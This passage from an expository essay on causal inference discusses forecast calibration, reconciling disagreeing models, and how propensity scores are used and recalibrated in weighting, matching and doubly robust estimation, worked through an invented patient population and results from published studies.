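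*The calibration question* (1984) rejects the standard itself because it holds that a long-run frequency has no bearing on the probability of any single event. It proposes a definition under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This protects coherence but has a serious drawback. The definition would count even someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no other, one of Kadane's own examples of a coherent person, as well calibrated.

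Dawid had left open whether some set of coherent beliefs might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that there is none. Suppose the chance of rain is 50 percentage points above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one minus the forecast otherwise. It then rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 30% of the time after a forecast of 70%. Such a dependence is far-fetched, but *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) shows that, for any given forecaster, most possible sequences of data, in a topological sense, make the forecasts uncalibrated. The forecaster is still certain of being calibrated, because the forecaster's own beliefs give all those sequences together a probability of zero.

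The theorem shows that coherence alone does not ensure that beliefs match the world. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling individual probabilities degrees of belief does not solve the reference class problem, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain the beliefs. Dawid later proposed trusting forecasters whose probabilities have passed many tests against outcomes. He denies that objective individual risks exist, but expects well-tested forecasters who use the same information to give similar probabilities.

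### Reconciling two models that disagree

Roth and colleagues prove a stronger result that applies to finite data and does not depend on any view about what probability is. If two models often give very different probabilities for the same individuals, they can be tested on the cases where they differ, and at least one of them must fail.

To apply the procedure to the coarse model and its rival, suppose that two researchers count any difference above 0.2 as a disagreement. The models then disagree about patients with only B, because the coarse model gives them 0.3 and the rival gives them 0.6. These patients have a single treatment rate, 0.4, so the coarse model is off by 0.1 and the rival by 0.2. The researchers correct the larger error by lowering the rival's output for the whole group to 0.4. This reduces the rival's Brier score by the group's share of the population times the square of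 the correction, 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The same correction for patients with only A raises the rival's output from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Type of patient | True probability given A and B | Coarse model | Rival model | Rival after two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

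The rival's score has fallen from 0.24 to 0.22, and the models now differ by only 0.1 for every patient, so the procedure stops.

In general, suppose two models differ by more than ε on a share α of the cases. The first model has the higher output in some of these cases and the second in the others, and one of these two groups contains at least half of them. Within that group the models' average outputs differ by at least ε, so at least one average is ε/2 or more away from the event's actual frequency. Correcting it improves the Brier score by at least

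(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the models disagree on a share of cases smaller than α. Each step uses only the frequency in a large group, so nobody needs to know any individual's probability.

Two models that disagree substantially therefore cannot both be correctly specified given the shared data, and at least one of them can be improved. Researchers often find equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Roth and colleagues explain that this happens when researchers consider only one kind of model, such as logistic regressions. The corrected version of a model may be of a different kind.

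The two models can agree and still be wrong. In the example, both end up with estimates that are too high for patients with neither fact and too low for patients with both. A smaller tolerance would allow further corrections but needs more data. The procedure requires cases that neither model was trained on, and the number required does not depend on how complicated the models are. Roth and colleagues call this number remarkably small. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is about 1/α² times the number needed to estimate the event's frequency in one group that makes up a share α of the population. That is a hundred times as many for a share of 10%, and ten thousand times as many for 1%.

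The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who has little reason to care that the models agree about almost everyone else. They make no claim about Kasey's true probability, but argue that such cases are rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person concerned. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* likewise concludes that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem across a population but cannot solve it for one individual.

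## What must a propensity score get right?

When a probability is used to estimate a treatment's effect, the choice of information set is no longer arbitrary, because the score has to condition on enough facts to make treated and untreated patients comparable. How accurate the score must be beyond that depends on how researchers use it. If they match or group patients by score, patients with different true probabilities only need to have different scores, but if they turn scores into weights, each score has to equal the true probability.

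### Two assumptions

Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. We only ever see one of the two outcomes for each person, so Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, rely on two assumptions, which they jointly call strong ignorability:

- No hidden confounder: among people with the same X, treatment is independent of Y(1) and Y(0).
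- Overlap: 0 < p(X) < 1, so every type of person has some chance of either treatment.

A randomised trial prevents hidden confounding and ensures overlap by design. In other studies, researchers usually cannot know whether there is a hidden confounder. If overlap fails because every person of some type receives the treatment, the data contain no information about how people of that type would fare without it.

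In the invented population, suppose Y indicates whether a patient returns to hospital within a year, and that exactly the patients with fact B return, treated or not. Then Y equals B, treatment has no effect on anyone, and any nonzero estimate of the effect is bias. Both assumptions hold given A and B, because the two facts determine the outcome and every type of patient has between a 20% and an 80% chance of treatment.

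With 100 patients of each type, doctors treat 20 of those with neither fact, 40 with only B, 60 with only A and 80 with both. Of the 200 treated patients, 120 have B and return to hospital, as do 80 of the 200 untreated patients. The raw difference in return rates is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so a treatment with no effect appears to cause returns to hospital.

### The balancing theorem

Rosenbaum and Rubin's central result is that, among people with the same propensity score, X has the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. Suppose young smokers and old non-smokers both have a 40% chance of treatment. Doctors treat 40% of each, so the two types appear in the same proportions in the treated group as in the untreated group.

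The proof compares two probabilities. Given X, the probability of treatment is p(X), and adding p(X) to the condition changes nothing because it is a function of X. Given only the score, the probability is the average of p(X) among people who share it:

P(D = 1 | p(X)) = E[p(X) | p(X)] = p(X).

The two are equal, so X provides no further information about D once the score is known. This property doesn't involve outcomes and holds even if there are hidden confounders.

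The assumption of no hidden confounder extends the result to outcomes:

P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), p(X)) = E[P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), X) | Y(1), Y(0), p(X)] = p(X).

The inner probability equals p(X) because, given X, treatment does not depend on the potential outcomes. Treatment is therefore as good as random among people with the same score. The difference in average outcome between the treated and the untreated at that score is the average effect for those people, and averaging these differences over the whole population gives the average treatment effect.

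Other functions of X can balance the groups too. Rosenbaum and Rubin prove that a function b(X) does so if and only if it is at least as fine as the propensity score, meaning that p(X) can be calculated from b(X). When this holds, people with the same b(X) also have the same p(X), so the average of p(X) among them is p(X) and the proof above applies. Otherwise, some types of people share a value of b(X) but differ in their chance of treatment, and the type with the higher chance will be over-represented among the treated people with that value.

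The coarse model fails in this way. Among the patients it scores 0.3, 67% of the treated have B (40 of 60), compared with 43% of the untreated (60 of 140). A score is balancing exactly when its grouping loss is zero, so a balancing score need not be calibrated.

### Weighting by the inverse of the score

Inverse probability weighting instead uses the scores to weight patients. Doctors treat 40 of the 100 patients with only B, so each treated patient of this type gets the weight 1/0.4 = 2.5, and together they represent all 100. Doing this for every type makes the weighted treated group match the whole population in size and mix of types. Untreated patients get the weight 1/(1 − p(X)).

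Sant'Anna and Song credit the resulting formula to a 1987 paper by Rosenbaum:

average treatment effect = E[DY / p(X)] − E[(1 − D)Y / (1 − p(X))].

To derive the formula, let μ₁(X) be the average of Y(1) among people with a given X, and μ₀(X) the average of Y(0). Among people with the same X, D and Y(1) are independent, so the average of DY is p(X)μ₁(X). Dividing by p(X) leaves μ₁(X), whose average over the population is E[Y(1)]. The same steps give E[Y(0)] for the untreated half of the formula. Overlap is necessary because the formula divides by p(X) and by 1 − p(X).

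For the weighted treated group to match the population's distribution of X, a weight w(X) must satisfy p(X)w(X) = 1 for every X, so w(X) must equal 1/p(X). *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) describes inverse propensity weights as the only ones that balance the distributions of traits between treatment groups.

### Weighting with the wrong scores

If a researcher uses q(X) instead of p(X), the same derivation shows what the estimate approaches as the sample grows:

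E[(p(X) / q(X)) μ₁(X)] − E[((1 − p(X)) / (1 − q(X))) μ₀(X)].

Each type's contribution is multiplied by p/q among the treated and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) among the untreated. These factors do not depend on the sample size, so more data does not help.

With the true scores, the weighted share of patients who return to hospital is 0.5 in both groups, so the estimated effect is 0. With the coarse model, the 40 treated patients with only B count as 40/0.3 = 133 and the 80 with both facts count as 80/0.7 = 114, for a total of about 248 out of 400, or 0.619. The untreated patients with B count as 60/0.7 + 20/0.3 = 152 out of 400, or 0.381. The estimated effect is +0.238, which is further from zero than the raw difference. Adjusting for A alone has increased the bias because the model leaves out B, as a later section explains.

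The overconfident model errs in the other direction. Under this model, the treated patients with B count as 40/0.4 + 80/0.9 = 189, or 0.472. The model gives the 20 untreated patients with both facts a 0.1 probability of going untreated, so each counts as 10 patients instead of the correct 5. Together with the untreated patients who have only B, they count as 300, or 0.75. The estimate is −0.278, so a treatment with no effect appears to keep people out of hospital.

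The overconfident model's weights add up to 489 in each group, for a population of 400. The usual repair is to divide each weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights. This gives 0.386 − 0.614 = −0.227, which is better but still badly wrong. Normalising doesn't help the coarse model, because a calibrated model's weights already add up to the right total in a large sample.

Normalising also stops the estimate from changing when a constant is added to everyone's outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the plain weighting estimate can change in this case, although the effect cannot. The textbook estimates the effect of a school meal programme on children's body mass index. The plain estimate is −1.516 and the normalised one −0.156, while a regression on the children's traits gives −0.017. Replacing scores below 0.1 with 0.1 and scores above 0.9 with 0.9 changes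 the plain estimate to −0.713. This stabilises the weights, but the cut-offs are arbitrary.

The accuracy of weighting depends on the relative error in the probability of the treatment a person actually received. Changing 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies a weight by 1.25, whereas changing 0.2 to 0.1 doubles it. Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, bound the error of the estimate in terms of the average size of 1 − p/q and its counterpart for the untreated, where p is the true probability of treatment and q is the modelled one. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) shows that modelled scores near 0 or 1 can worsen the bias when the treatment's effect varies between people. It favours alternatives such as overlap weights, which give people with extreme scores very little influence but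 estimate the effect in a different population.

Recalibrating the overconfident model restores the true probabilities and reduces its bias to 0. Real models seldom have zero grouping loss, so experiments are needed to measure how much recalibration helps them.

### Why matching is more forgiving

In matching, researchers pair each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar score. In stratification, they divide patients into groups by score, compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and average the differences. In both methods, they use the score only to decide which patients to compare.

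A one-to-one distortion of the score does not change those decisions when patients are compared only with others who have the same score. The overconfident model still gives each type of patient a different score, so it produces the same groups as the true scores. Patients in each group have the same outcome whether treated or not, so the estimated effect is 0. The distortion can bias weighting, however, because weighting uses the distorted scores in its calculation.

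The true effect in the invented population is 0. The model with swapped outputs gives 0.6 to patients with only B and 0.4 to those with only A.

| Model | Expected Brier score | Weighting | Normalised weighting | Stratifying by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights for A and B | 0.205 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Overconfident | 0.205 | −0.278 | −0.227 | 0 |
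| Coarse | 0.21 | +0.238 | +0.238 | +0.238 |
| Swapped outputs | 0.22 | −0.208 | −0.200 | 0 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.200 |

The Brier score predicts bias poorly here. The equal-weights and overconfident models have the same score, but one is almost three times as biased as the other under weighting. The swapped model has a worse score than the coarse model but is unbiased under stratification.

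For each calibrated model, weighting and stratification agree. This is true in general. If c(q) is the calibration curve, weighting by 1/c(q) gives

E[DY / c(q)] = E[ E[DY | q] / P(D = 1 | q) ] = E[ E[Y | D = 1, q] ],

which is the stratified average for the treated. Recalibrating a score before weighting therefore gives, in a large sample, what stratifying by the original score would have given. Neither can remove the bias that comes from grouping loss.

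In practice, scores take so many values that few patients share one, so researchers have to group patients with similar scores into strata. The order of the scores matters because a distortion that shuffled them would put very different patients in the same stratum. *A First Course in Causal Inference* says that stratification needs the correct ordering of the scores, not their exact values.

Merging can also leave bias, even when the scores are the true ones. Dividing the true scores into two strata, below and above 0.5, would produce the same groups as the coarse model and the same bias of 0.238. Rosenbaum and Rubin recommend five strata, following William Cochran's earlier finding that five remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions. With a fixed number of strata, some bias remains however large the dataset is, so researchers with more data should use more strata.

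Rosenbaum and Rubin divided 1,515 patients with coronary artery disease into five strata by propensity score. Of these patients, 590 had bypass surgery and the rest received drugs. Each stratum had 303 patients, of whom 26 had surgery in the lowest stratum and 234 in the highest. They compared the treatment groups on 74 traits, using a statistic that is about 1 on average when treatment is random. Its median was 10.9 before stratification and 0.2 afterwards. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reproduces figures in which surgical patients improved more often than drug patients in every stratum. The difference in improvement rates averages about 0.31 over the strata, compared with a raw difference of about 0.34.

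### Doubly robust estimators

A researcher who does not trust the propensity model can add a model of the outcome. Let m₁(X) and m₀(X) be its predictions of Y with and without treatment. The doubly robust estimator of the average outcome under treatment starts from the average prediction and uses weighting to correct the prediction errors seen among the treated:

E[ m₁(X) + D(Y − m₁(X)) / q(X) ].

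Subtracting the true average E[Y(1)] leaves

E[ (D/q(X) − 1)(Y(1) − m₁(X)) ].

Among people with the same X, D and Y(1) are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the bias is

E[ ((p(X) − q(X)) / q(X)) × (μ₁(X) − m₁(X)) ].

It is zero if either the propensity model or the outcome model is exactly right. The untreated half has an analogous bias with 1 − q(X) in the denominator. Taking the two halves together, Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators*, give the bias of the estimated effect:

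E[ (p − q)(μ₁ − m₁) / q ] + E[ (p − q)(μ₀ − m₀) / (1 − q) ].

In the running example, an outcome model that correctly predicts Y = B makes the estimate 0 with any scores, even 0.5 for everyone. If the model instead predicts a 25% chance of returning to hospital for patients without B and 75% for those with B, its errors are half as large as those of a model that predicts 50% for everyone. The bias with the overconfident scores is then −0.139, half the plain weighting bias. If the model predicts that only patients without B will return, the bias is −0.556, twice the plain weighting bias.

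The two models' errors are multiplied for each patient and then averaged, so it matters whether both models are wrong for the same patients. If the propensity model and the outcome model both use only A, the doubly robust estimate is +0.238, the same as the coarse model gives alone.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* tests the doubly robust estimator in a simulation with 500 datasets of 500 people each. When only the propensity model was wrong, the average bias was −0.76 for plain weighting and −0.01 for the doubly robust estimator. When the outcome model was also wrong, the doubly robust estimator had the largest bias of the four estimators, 0.16, compared with −0.08 for the outcome model alone. The textbook calls the doubly robust estimator "doubly fragile" in that case.

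The doubly robust estimator can be less biased than weighting alone even when both of its models are wrong. Waernbaum and Pazzagli give a numerical example in which both models have the wrong functional form and the true effect is 5.94. The bias is −0.16 for plain weighting, 0.05 for normalised weighting and −0.02 for the doubly robust estimator. They conclude that the doubly robust estimator will often be less biased, but that this is not guaranteed. Das, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies*, also found the doubly robust estimator stable in most of their 16 simulated scenarios. Plain weighting was highly sensitive to a wrong propensity model, and flexible methods such as random forests sometimes made it worse by producing unstable scores. Their wrong propensity models left out two of the nine traits that affected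 treatment and also added irrelevant interactions, so the simulations do not separate the effect of missing information from that of a wrong functional form.

### Why estimated scores can beat the true ones

Weighting by the true propensity scores, if a researcher had them, would remove the bias but usually would not give the most precise estimates. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, prove that weighting by a sufficiently flexible estimate of the score achieves the smallest large-sample variance possible without further assumptions about the outcome, whereas weighting by the true score generally does not.

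The reason is chance imbalance. Suppose 100 patients have only B and a true treatment probability of 0.4, but doctors happen to treat 45 of them. All 100 return to hospital. With the true score, the treated count as 45/0.4 = 112.5 patients and the untreated as 55/0.6 = 91.7, so the treatment seems to raise this type's rate by 0.208. With the estimated score of 0.45, each group counts as exactly 100 and the difference is 0. Herren and Hahn (2023), in *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation*, show that when X takes only a few values, estimated scores always give the plain difference between treated and untreated averages within each type, while true scores multiply each average by the ratio of the actual to the expected share of patients in that group.

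The extra variance from using the true scores, for a sample of n people, is

E[ p(1 − p) (μ₁/p + μ₀/(1 − p))² ] / n.

In the invented population this variance is 2.60/n, so with 1,000 patients the plain weighting estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. With estimated scores, the estimate is exactly 0 in every sample where each type includes both treated and untreated patients. The difference is this large because A and B completely determine the outcome. In real data the outcome also varies among people with the same X, and that variation remains whichever scores the researcher uses.

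Hirano and colleagues attribute the gain to the use of extra information. The true score implies that D should average p(X) among people with each X. Plain weighting by the true score does not correct for the sample's departure from this average, but weighting by the estimated score does. The gain is therefore also available in randomised trials, where researchers set the probability of treatment. *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) shows that, in a trial, estimating the score from patients' baseline traits cannot increase the large-sample variance of normalised weighting, and can reduce it when traits that predict the outcome are unbalanced by chance.

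A wrong model is still a problem. The proof by Hirano and colleagues requires the estimate to approach p(X) as the sample grows, and a logistic regression with the wrong functional form never does. The proof also requires the true score to stay away from 0 and 1 and to have at least seven times as many continuous derivatives as there are traits in X, so seventy for ten traits. The estimate may need far more data than a study has to get close enough to p(X).

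Herren and Hahn show that a known score is still useful for deciding which types to combine. If two types have the same chance of treatment and the same distribution of outcomes, estimating a separate score for each only adds noise, so combining them gives a more precise estimate. But if their outcomes differ, combining them can make the estimate less precise, because the separate scores also adjust for a trait that predicts the outcome.

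## Does calibrating propensity scores improve effect estimates?

Recalibration helps most when a flexible model produces overconfident scores and a researcher turns them into weights. It usually does little for logistic regression, and it cannot remove bias caused by grouping loss. "Calibration" can also mean covariate balancing, a different procedure that chooses weights so that the treated and untreated groups match on selected traits.

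### How recalibration works

Deshpande and Kuleshov add a calibration step to ordinary propensity score weighting. They fit a propensity model on one part of the data and use it to score the people in the other part. They then fit a map from these scores to whether each person received the treatment, and weight by the mapped scores. The map needs separate data because a flexible model's scores for the people it was trained on tend to be too close to the treatments they received.

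The two common kinds of map are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers, which is stable in small samples but has a fixed shape. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and the height of each step is the treatment rate among the people on it. It can take any increasing shape but overfits easily, so Deshpande and Kuleshov prefer the logistic curve when they have fewer than about 1,000 cases for fitting the map.

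With unlimited data, isotonic regression corrects the overconfident model completely and leaves the coarse model unchanged. Platt scaling turns the overconfident model's outputs into 0.197, 0.413, 0.587 and 0.803. These are slightly off because the distortion is not exactly a logistic curve, but the bias of the weighting estimate shrinks from −0.278 to −0.019. Isotonic regression only partly repairs the model with swapped outputs because it cannot reverse their order, and the bias shrinks from −0.208 to −0.100.

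### Is calibration necessary?

Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that, for any miscalibrated propensity model, there is some outcome for which weighting gives the wrong effect, however large the sample. In their example, the only covariate is a trait that half the population has. Only treated people with the trait experience the outcome, so the true effect is 0.5. If the true probability of treatment for people with the trait is p and the model predicts q, the weighting estimate is 0.5 × p/q, which is wrong whenever q differs from p.

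This illustration counts equally against some calibrated models. Suppose people with the trait have a 0.7 chance of treatment and the others a 0.3 chance, and a model outputs 0.5 for everyone. The model is calibrated, but the estimate is 0.5 × 0.7/0.5 = 0.7.

The full proof, in the appendix, does use miscalibration. It takes an output q where the treatment rate is c(q) instead of q, and an outcome that treatment causes in exactly the people with that output. These people all have the same weight, so the estimate is the true effect multiplied by c(q)/q. For example, if treatment sends every patient with neither fact back to hospital and affects nobody else, the true effect is 0.25. The overconfident model gives these patients a score of 0.1, but their treatment rate is 0.2, so its estimate is 0.50.

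A calibrated model passes this test but can fail others. If treatment affects everyone to whom the coarse model gives a score of 0.3, its estimate is correct. If treatment affects only the patients with B but not A, the true effect is 0.25 but the estimate is 0.25 × 0.4/0.3 = 0.33.

The general pattern is easier to see in an equation. Weighting the treated group recovers the population average of some function h(X) when

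E[(D/q(X) − 1) h(X)] = 0.

A model is calibrated if and only if the equation holds for every h that depends on X only through the model's output. It is correctly specified if and only if the equation holds for every h. The theorem is therefore true but weaker than it sounds. Weighting works for every possible outcome only if the model gives the true probabilities, which are always calibrated. For one particular outcome, calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the right effect. Deshpande and Kuleshov acknowledge that a miscalibrated model can happen to give the right effect, and that a model that gives everyone the overall treatment rate is calibrated but useless.

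For a calibrated model, the ratio p/q averages 1 among people who share an output. Errors within such a group cancel unless the people who are more likely to receive the treatment also tend to have different outcomes. The remaining bias is

E[Cov(p, μ₁ | q) / q] + E[Cov(p, μ₀ | q) / (1 − q)],

where Cov(p, μ₁ | q) is the covariance between the true probability and the average treated outcome among people with output q. In both of the coarse model's groups, the covariance is 0.05, and 0.05/0.3 + 0.05/0.7 = 0.238. The rival model that uses only B is off by 0.2 for every patient, twice as much as the coarse model. But all the patients who share one of its outputs have the same outcome, so the covariance is zero and its estimated effect is exactly 0.

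The covariance is also zero whenever the grouping loss is zero. Deshpande and Kuleshov prove separately for this case that weighting by a calibrated model is accurate in large samples. The case requires the model to always give different outputs to people with different treatment probabilities, which they describe as a strong condition in practice.

### Extreme weights and the error bound

Deshpande and Kuleshov's result about extreme weights is more useful in practice. If everyone's true probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, so does every output of a calibrated model, because each output is an average of true probabilities. The true probabilities in the invented population run from 0.2 to 0.8, so no calibrated model can produce a weight above 5, while the overconfident model produces weights of 10.

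The result assumes perfect calibration, which an estimated map does not guarantee. If nobody on the lowest step of an isotonic map received the treatment, that step's height is 0. A treated person from another part of the data who falls on that step gets an infinite weight.

Deshpande and Kuleshov also argue that recalibration always tightens their bound on the error of the estimated effect. For the doubly robust estimator, this bound is the outcome model's largest error multiplied by the sum of two averages: the average size of 1 − p/q, where p is the true propensity score and q the estimated one, and its counterpart for the untreated. Their proof relies on fitting the recalibration map with a strictly proper loss, but the loss they choose is not proper. It equals 1/r − 1, where r is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. When the true probability is 0.2, the expected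 loss is lowest at an output of 1/3 rather than 0.2.

Calibration can loosen the bound. Suppose an underconfident version of the coarse model also uses only A, but gives 0.4 to patients without it and 0.6 to patients with it, when the true treatment rates are 0.3 and 0.7. The sum of the two averages is 0.417 for this model and 0.476 for the calibrated coarse model. The weighting estimate is also less biased before recalibration, at +0.208 compared with +0.238. Recalibration reduces the scores' mean squared error, measured against the true scores, but the bias depends on relative errors and on how they are related to the outcome.

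### Deshpande and Kuleshov's experiments

Deshpande and Kuleshov's main experiment simulates a drug study in which patients differ in sex, age and severity of disease, and the outcome is the time to recovery. The true effect, the ratio of average recovery time with the drug to average recovery time without it, is 0.368. Each of the four simulations has its own rule for who receives the drug. In simulation A, patients of one sex receive it if they are over 45, and patients of the other sex if their severity score is above 0.3. They estimate the propensity score by logistic regression, which cannot represent such rules, and use the resulting weights to train a model of recovery time. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect over ten runs.

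| Simulation | No weighting | Logistic regression scores | The same scores, recalibrated | Covariate balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.498 | 0.348 | 0.107 | 0.509 |
| B | 0.223 | 0.211 | 0.195 | 0.190 |
| C | 0.279 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.169 |
| D | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.092 |

Recalibration reduced the error in all four, but the reduction was large only in A. In B and C it was 0.016.

Even the result in A is hard to interpret, because the rules fully determine who is treated. Every patient's true probability of treatment is 0 or 1, so there is no overlap, and the theory behind weighting does not apply. A perfectly correct propensity model would give every patient a weight of 1, which is the same as no weighting and would have an error of 0.498. The improvement in A therefore cannot show that scores closer to the truth give better estimates. In a variant of simulation D, patients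 received the treatment prescribed by the rule only 99% of the time. Recalibration then reduced the average error for all six kinds of model that Deshpande and Kuleshov tried, for example from 0.031 to 0.016 for logistic regression.

In another experiment, a neural network estimated the propensity score from pictures of handwritten digits. With calibration, the error fell from 0.107 to 0.095, a difference smaller than the standard error of the first number.

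The most striking result comes from simulated genetic studies. Researchers looking for genetic variants that affect a trait have to account for ancestry, because people with shared ancestors have similar genes and often similar traits for other reasons. In simulations of 4,000 people, Deshpande and Kuleshov treat each variant in turn as the treatment and all the others as covariates. They measure the distance between the lists of estimated and true effects.

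The experiment with 1,000 variants used naive Bayes, a simple, fast classifier that assumes the other variants are independent given the treatment. Its error was 1,456 before recalibration and 18.2 afterwards. The first figure is so large mainly because the original weights were bad. Naive Bayes counts correlated variants as separate evidence, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. After recalibration it was about as accurate as a linear mixed model, a standard tool in the field, whose error was 19.9 with a standard error of 3.6. Recalibrated naive Bayes also processed 47.6 variants per second, compared with 19.5 for recalibrated logistic regression, whose error was 23.6.

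With 100 variants, recalibration improved weighting in all six kinds of simulated population, but the mixed model had a lower error than recalibrated weighting in four of them. The mixed model's error was 10.09, against 10.86 for recalibrated weighting, in a population based on the Human Genome Diversity Project, and 13.13 against 13.62 in another. The difference was less than 0.2 in the other two. Recalibrated weighting did best relative to the mixed model in a population with sharply separated ancestry groups, where its error was 8.13 against 10.24.

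### Which models benefit

Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni (2022), in *Propensity score models are better when post-calibrated*, simulated 10,000 people with four traits and known propensity scores. They stretched or shrank the log-odds of the true scores by a chosen factor, then recalibrated them with Platt scaling. The stronger the distortion, the larger the error in the estimated effect, and the more of that error recalibration removed.

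They then tried five kinds of propensity model on semi-synthetic data from a 2016 competition, which combined 58 real traits of 4,802 people with simulated treatments and outcomes. Recalibration improved random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, much more than it improved logistic regression and its regularised versions. Ordinary logistic regression minimises the logarithmic score, so it tends to be fairly well calibrated already. Some recalibrated tree models had smaller errors than the logistic ones.

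Gutman and colleagues found that recalibration reduced the error without consistently improving the balance of traits between the groups, and they concluded that better balance did not explain the gain. That conclusion is doubtful, because weights from the true scores work by balancing the distribution of X. They measured balance by the largest difference in the average of any single trait, which can miss differences in how traits combine. They note this limitation in the online appendix to the published version, *Improving Inverse Probability Weighting by post-calibrating its propensity scores*, and report that balance did improve consistently in a simpler simulation with independent traits.

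The appendix also reports the experiments with matching and stratification instead of weighting. Recalibration left the estimates essentially unchanged, as expected, because an increasing map keeps people in the same order. The estimates changed slightly only when the strata had fixed boundaries, because some people near a boundary moved across it, and the errors rose or fell at random.

Rabenseifner, Klaassen and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, reran the drug study with treatment that depends partly on chance, along with three other simulations. They used 2,000 people in each test, except in the simulation where one person in ten receives the treatment, which used 4,000. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated effect before and after isotonic recalibration.

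| Simulation | Weighting, logistic regression | Weighting, gradient boosting | Doubly robust, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 traits, logistic treatment rule | 0.16 → 0.09 | 1.77 → 0.16 | 0.60 → 0.08 |
| Drug study with chance in treatment | 0.12 → 0.11 | 2.98 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.12 |
| Four traits, complicated outcome | 0.08 → 0.08 | 2.07 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.07 |
| One in ten treated | 0.15 → 0.08 | 8.45 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

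Recalibration greatly improves gradient boosting's estimates, but with weighting alone, recalibrated boosting was still worse than unrecalibrated logistic regression in two of the four simulations. One of these was the drug study, whose treatment rule resembles a decision tree and should favour boosting. Random forests did even worse before recalibration, with errors in the billions in the drug study because some scores were practically 0 or 1.

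In the drug study, the gain from calibrating logistic regression almost disappears when treatment is assigned partly at random. Rabenseifner and colleagues conclude that Deshpande and Kuleshov's large improvements for logistic regression came from assigning treatment by deterministic rules.

They also state that recalibration does no harm to methods that already work well, provided that researchers split the data sensibly. But in their own results, when one person in ten received the treatment, recalibration raised the error of one such estimator from 0.06 to 0.09 with both random forests and boosting. This estimator assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and extreme scores hardly affect it because it uses the difference D − q instead of dividing by q.

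### Which data to use for the map

Recalibration uses up data, which matters most in small samples, where scores are least reliable. The cautious approach is to use data from different people to fit the propensity model, fit the recalibration map and estimate the effect. Rabenseifner and colleagues report that Ballinari and Bearth (2025) took this approach and found it unstable in small samples. In the new version of the drug study, the doubly robust estimator with logistic scores had an error of 0.23 with this approach and 0.11 without recalibration.

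The alternative is to calibrate the scores and estimate the effect using the same people. The researcher divides the sample into several parts, scores each part with a model trained on the others, and fits one calibration map to all the scores. Rabenseifner and colleagues prove that this preserves the usual large-sample guarantees for doubly robust estimates if the map comes from a sufficiently simple family, such as increasing step functions. In the drug study, this approach gave an error of 0.11 with logistic scores.

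Reuse also avoids infinite weights. A treated person's own treatment counts towards the height of their step, so the height cannot be 0. The weights of the treated people on each step then add up to the number of people on that step.

Lars van der Laan and colleagues (2024) also fit isotonic maps on the full sample, but use separate maps for the treated and the untreated. They prove that the calibration error shrinks at least as fast as N to the power −2/3 for a sample of N people, however many traits X contains. Their theorem does not cover grouping loss, which usually becomes harder to remove as the number of traits grows. Rabenseifner and colleagues found no need for separate maps, and think the instability of isotonic regression in earlier work was mostly due to small samples.

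### Balancing the traits directly

Researchers who use weighting normally check whether the weighted groups have similar traits and, if not, add terms to the propensity model and try again. Tan (2017), in *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data*, objects that this takes a lot of work, involves arbitrary choices and may never reach balance. Tan also cites Kang and Schafer (2007), who showed that weighting and doubly robust estimates can be poor even when the propensity model seems nearly correct, because a few treated people get very small scores and therefore huge weights.

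Covariate balancing makes balance a condition of the fit. For a logistic propensity model, the researcher chooses a list of functions f(X), such as age, age squared and blood pressure, and picks the coefficients that make the sample average of

(D/q(X) − 1) f(X)

equal to zero for every function on the list. This is the earlier equation with f in place of h. Recalibration enforces that equation for functions of the score, and balancing enforces it for functions of the traits that the researcher has picked. If the list includes a constant, the weights of the treated add up to the sample size, so normalising them changes nothing. A matching set of equations for the untreated uses 1 − D and 1 − q(X). When the logistic model is wrong, the two sets generally have different solutions, and each person ends up with one score for estimating outcomes with treatment and another for outcomes without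 it.

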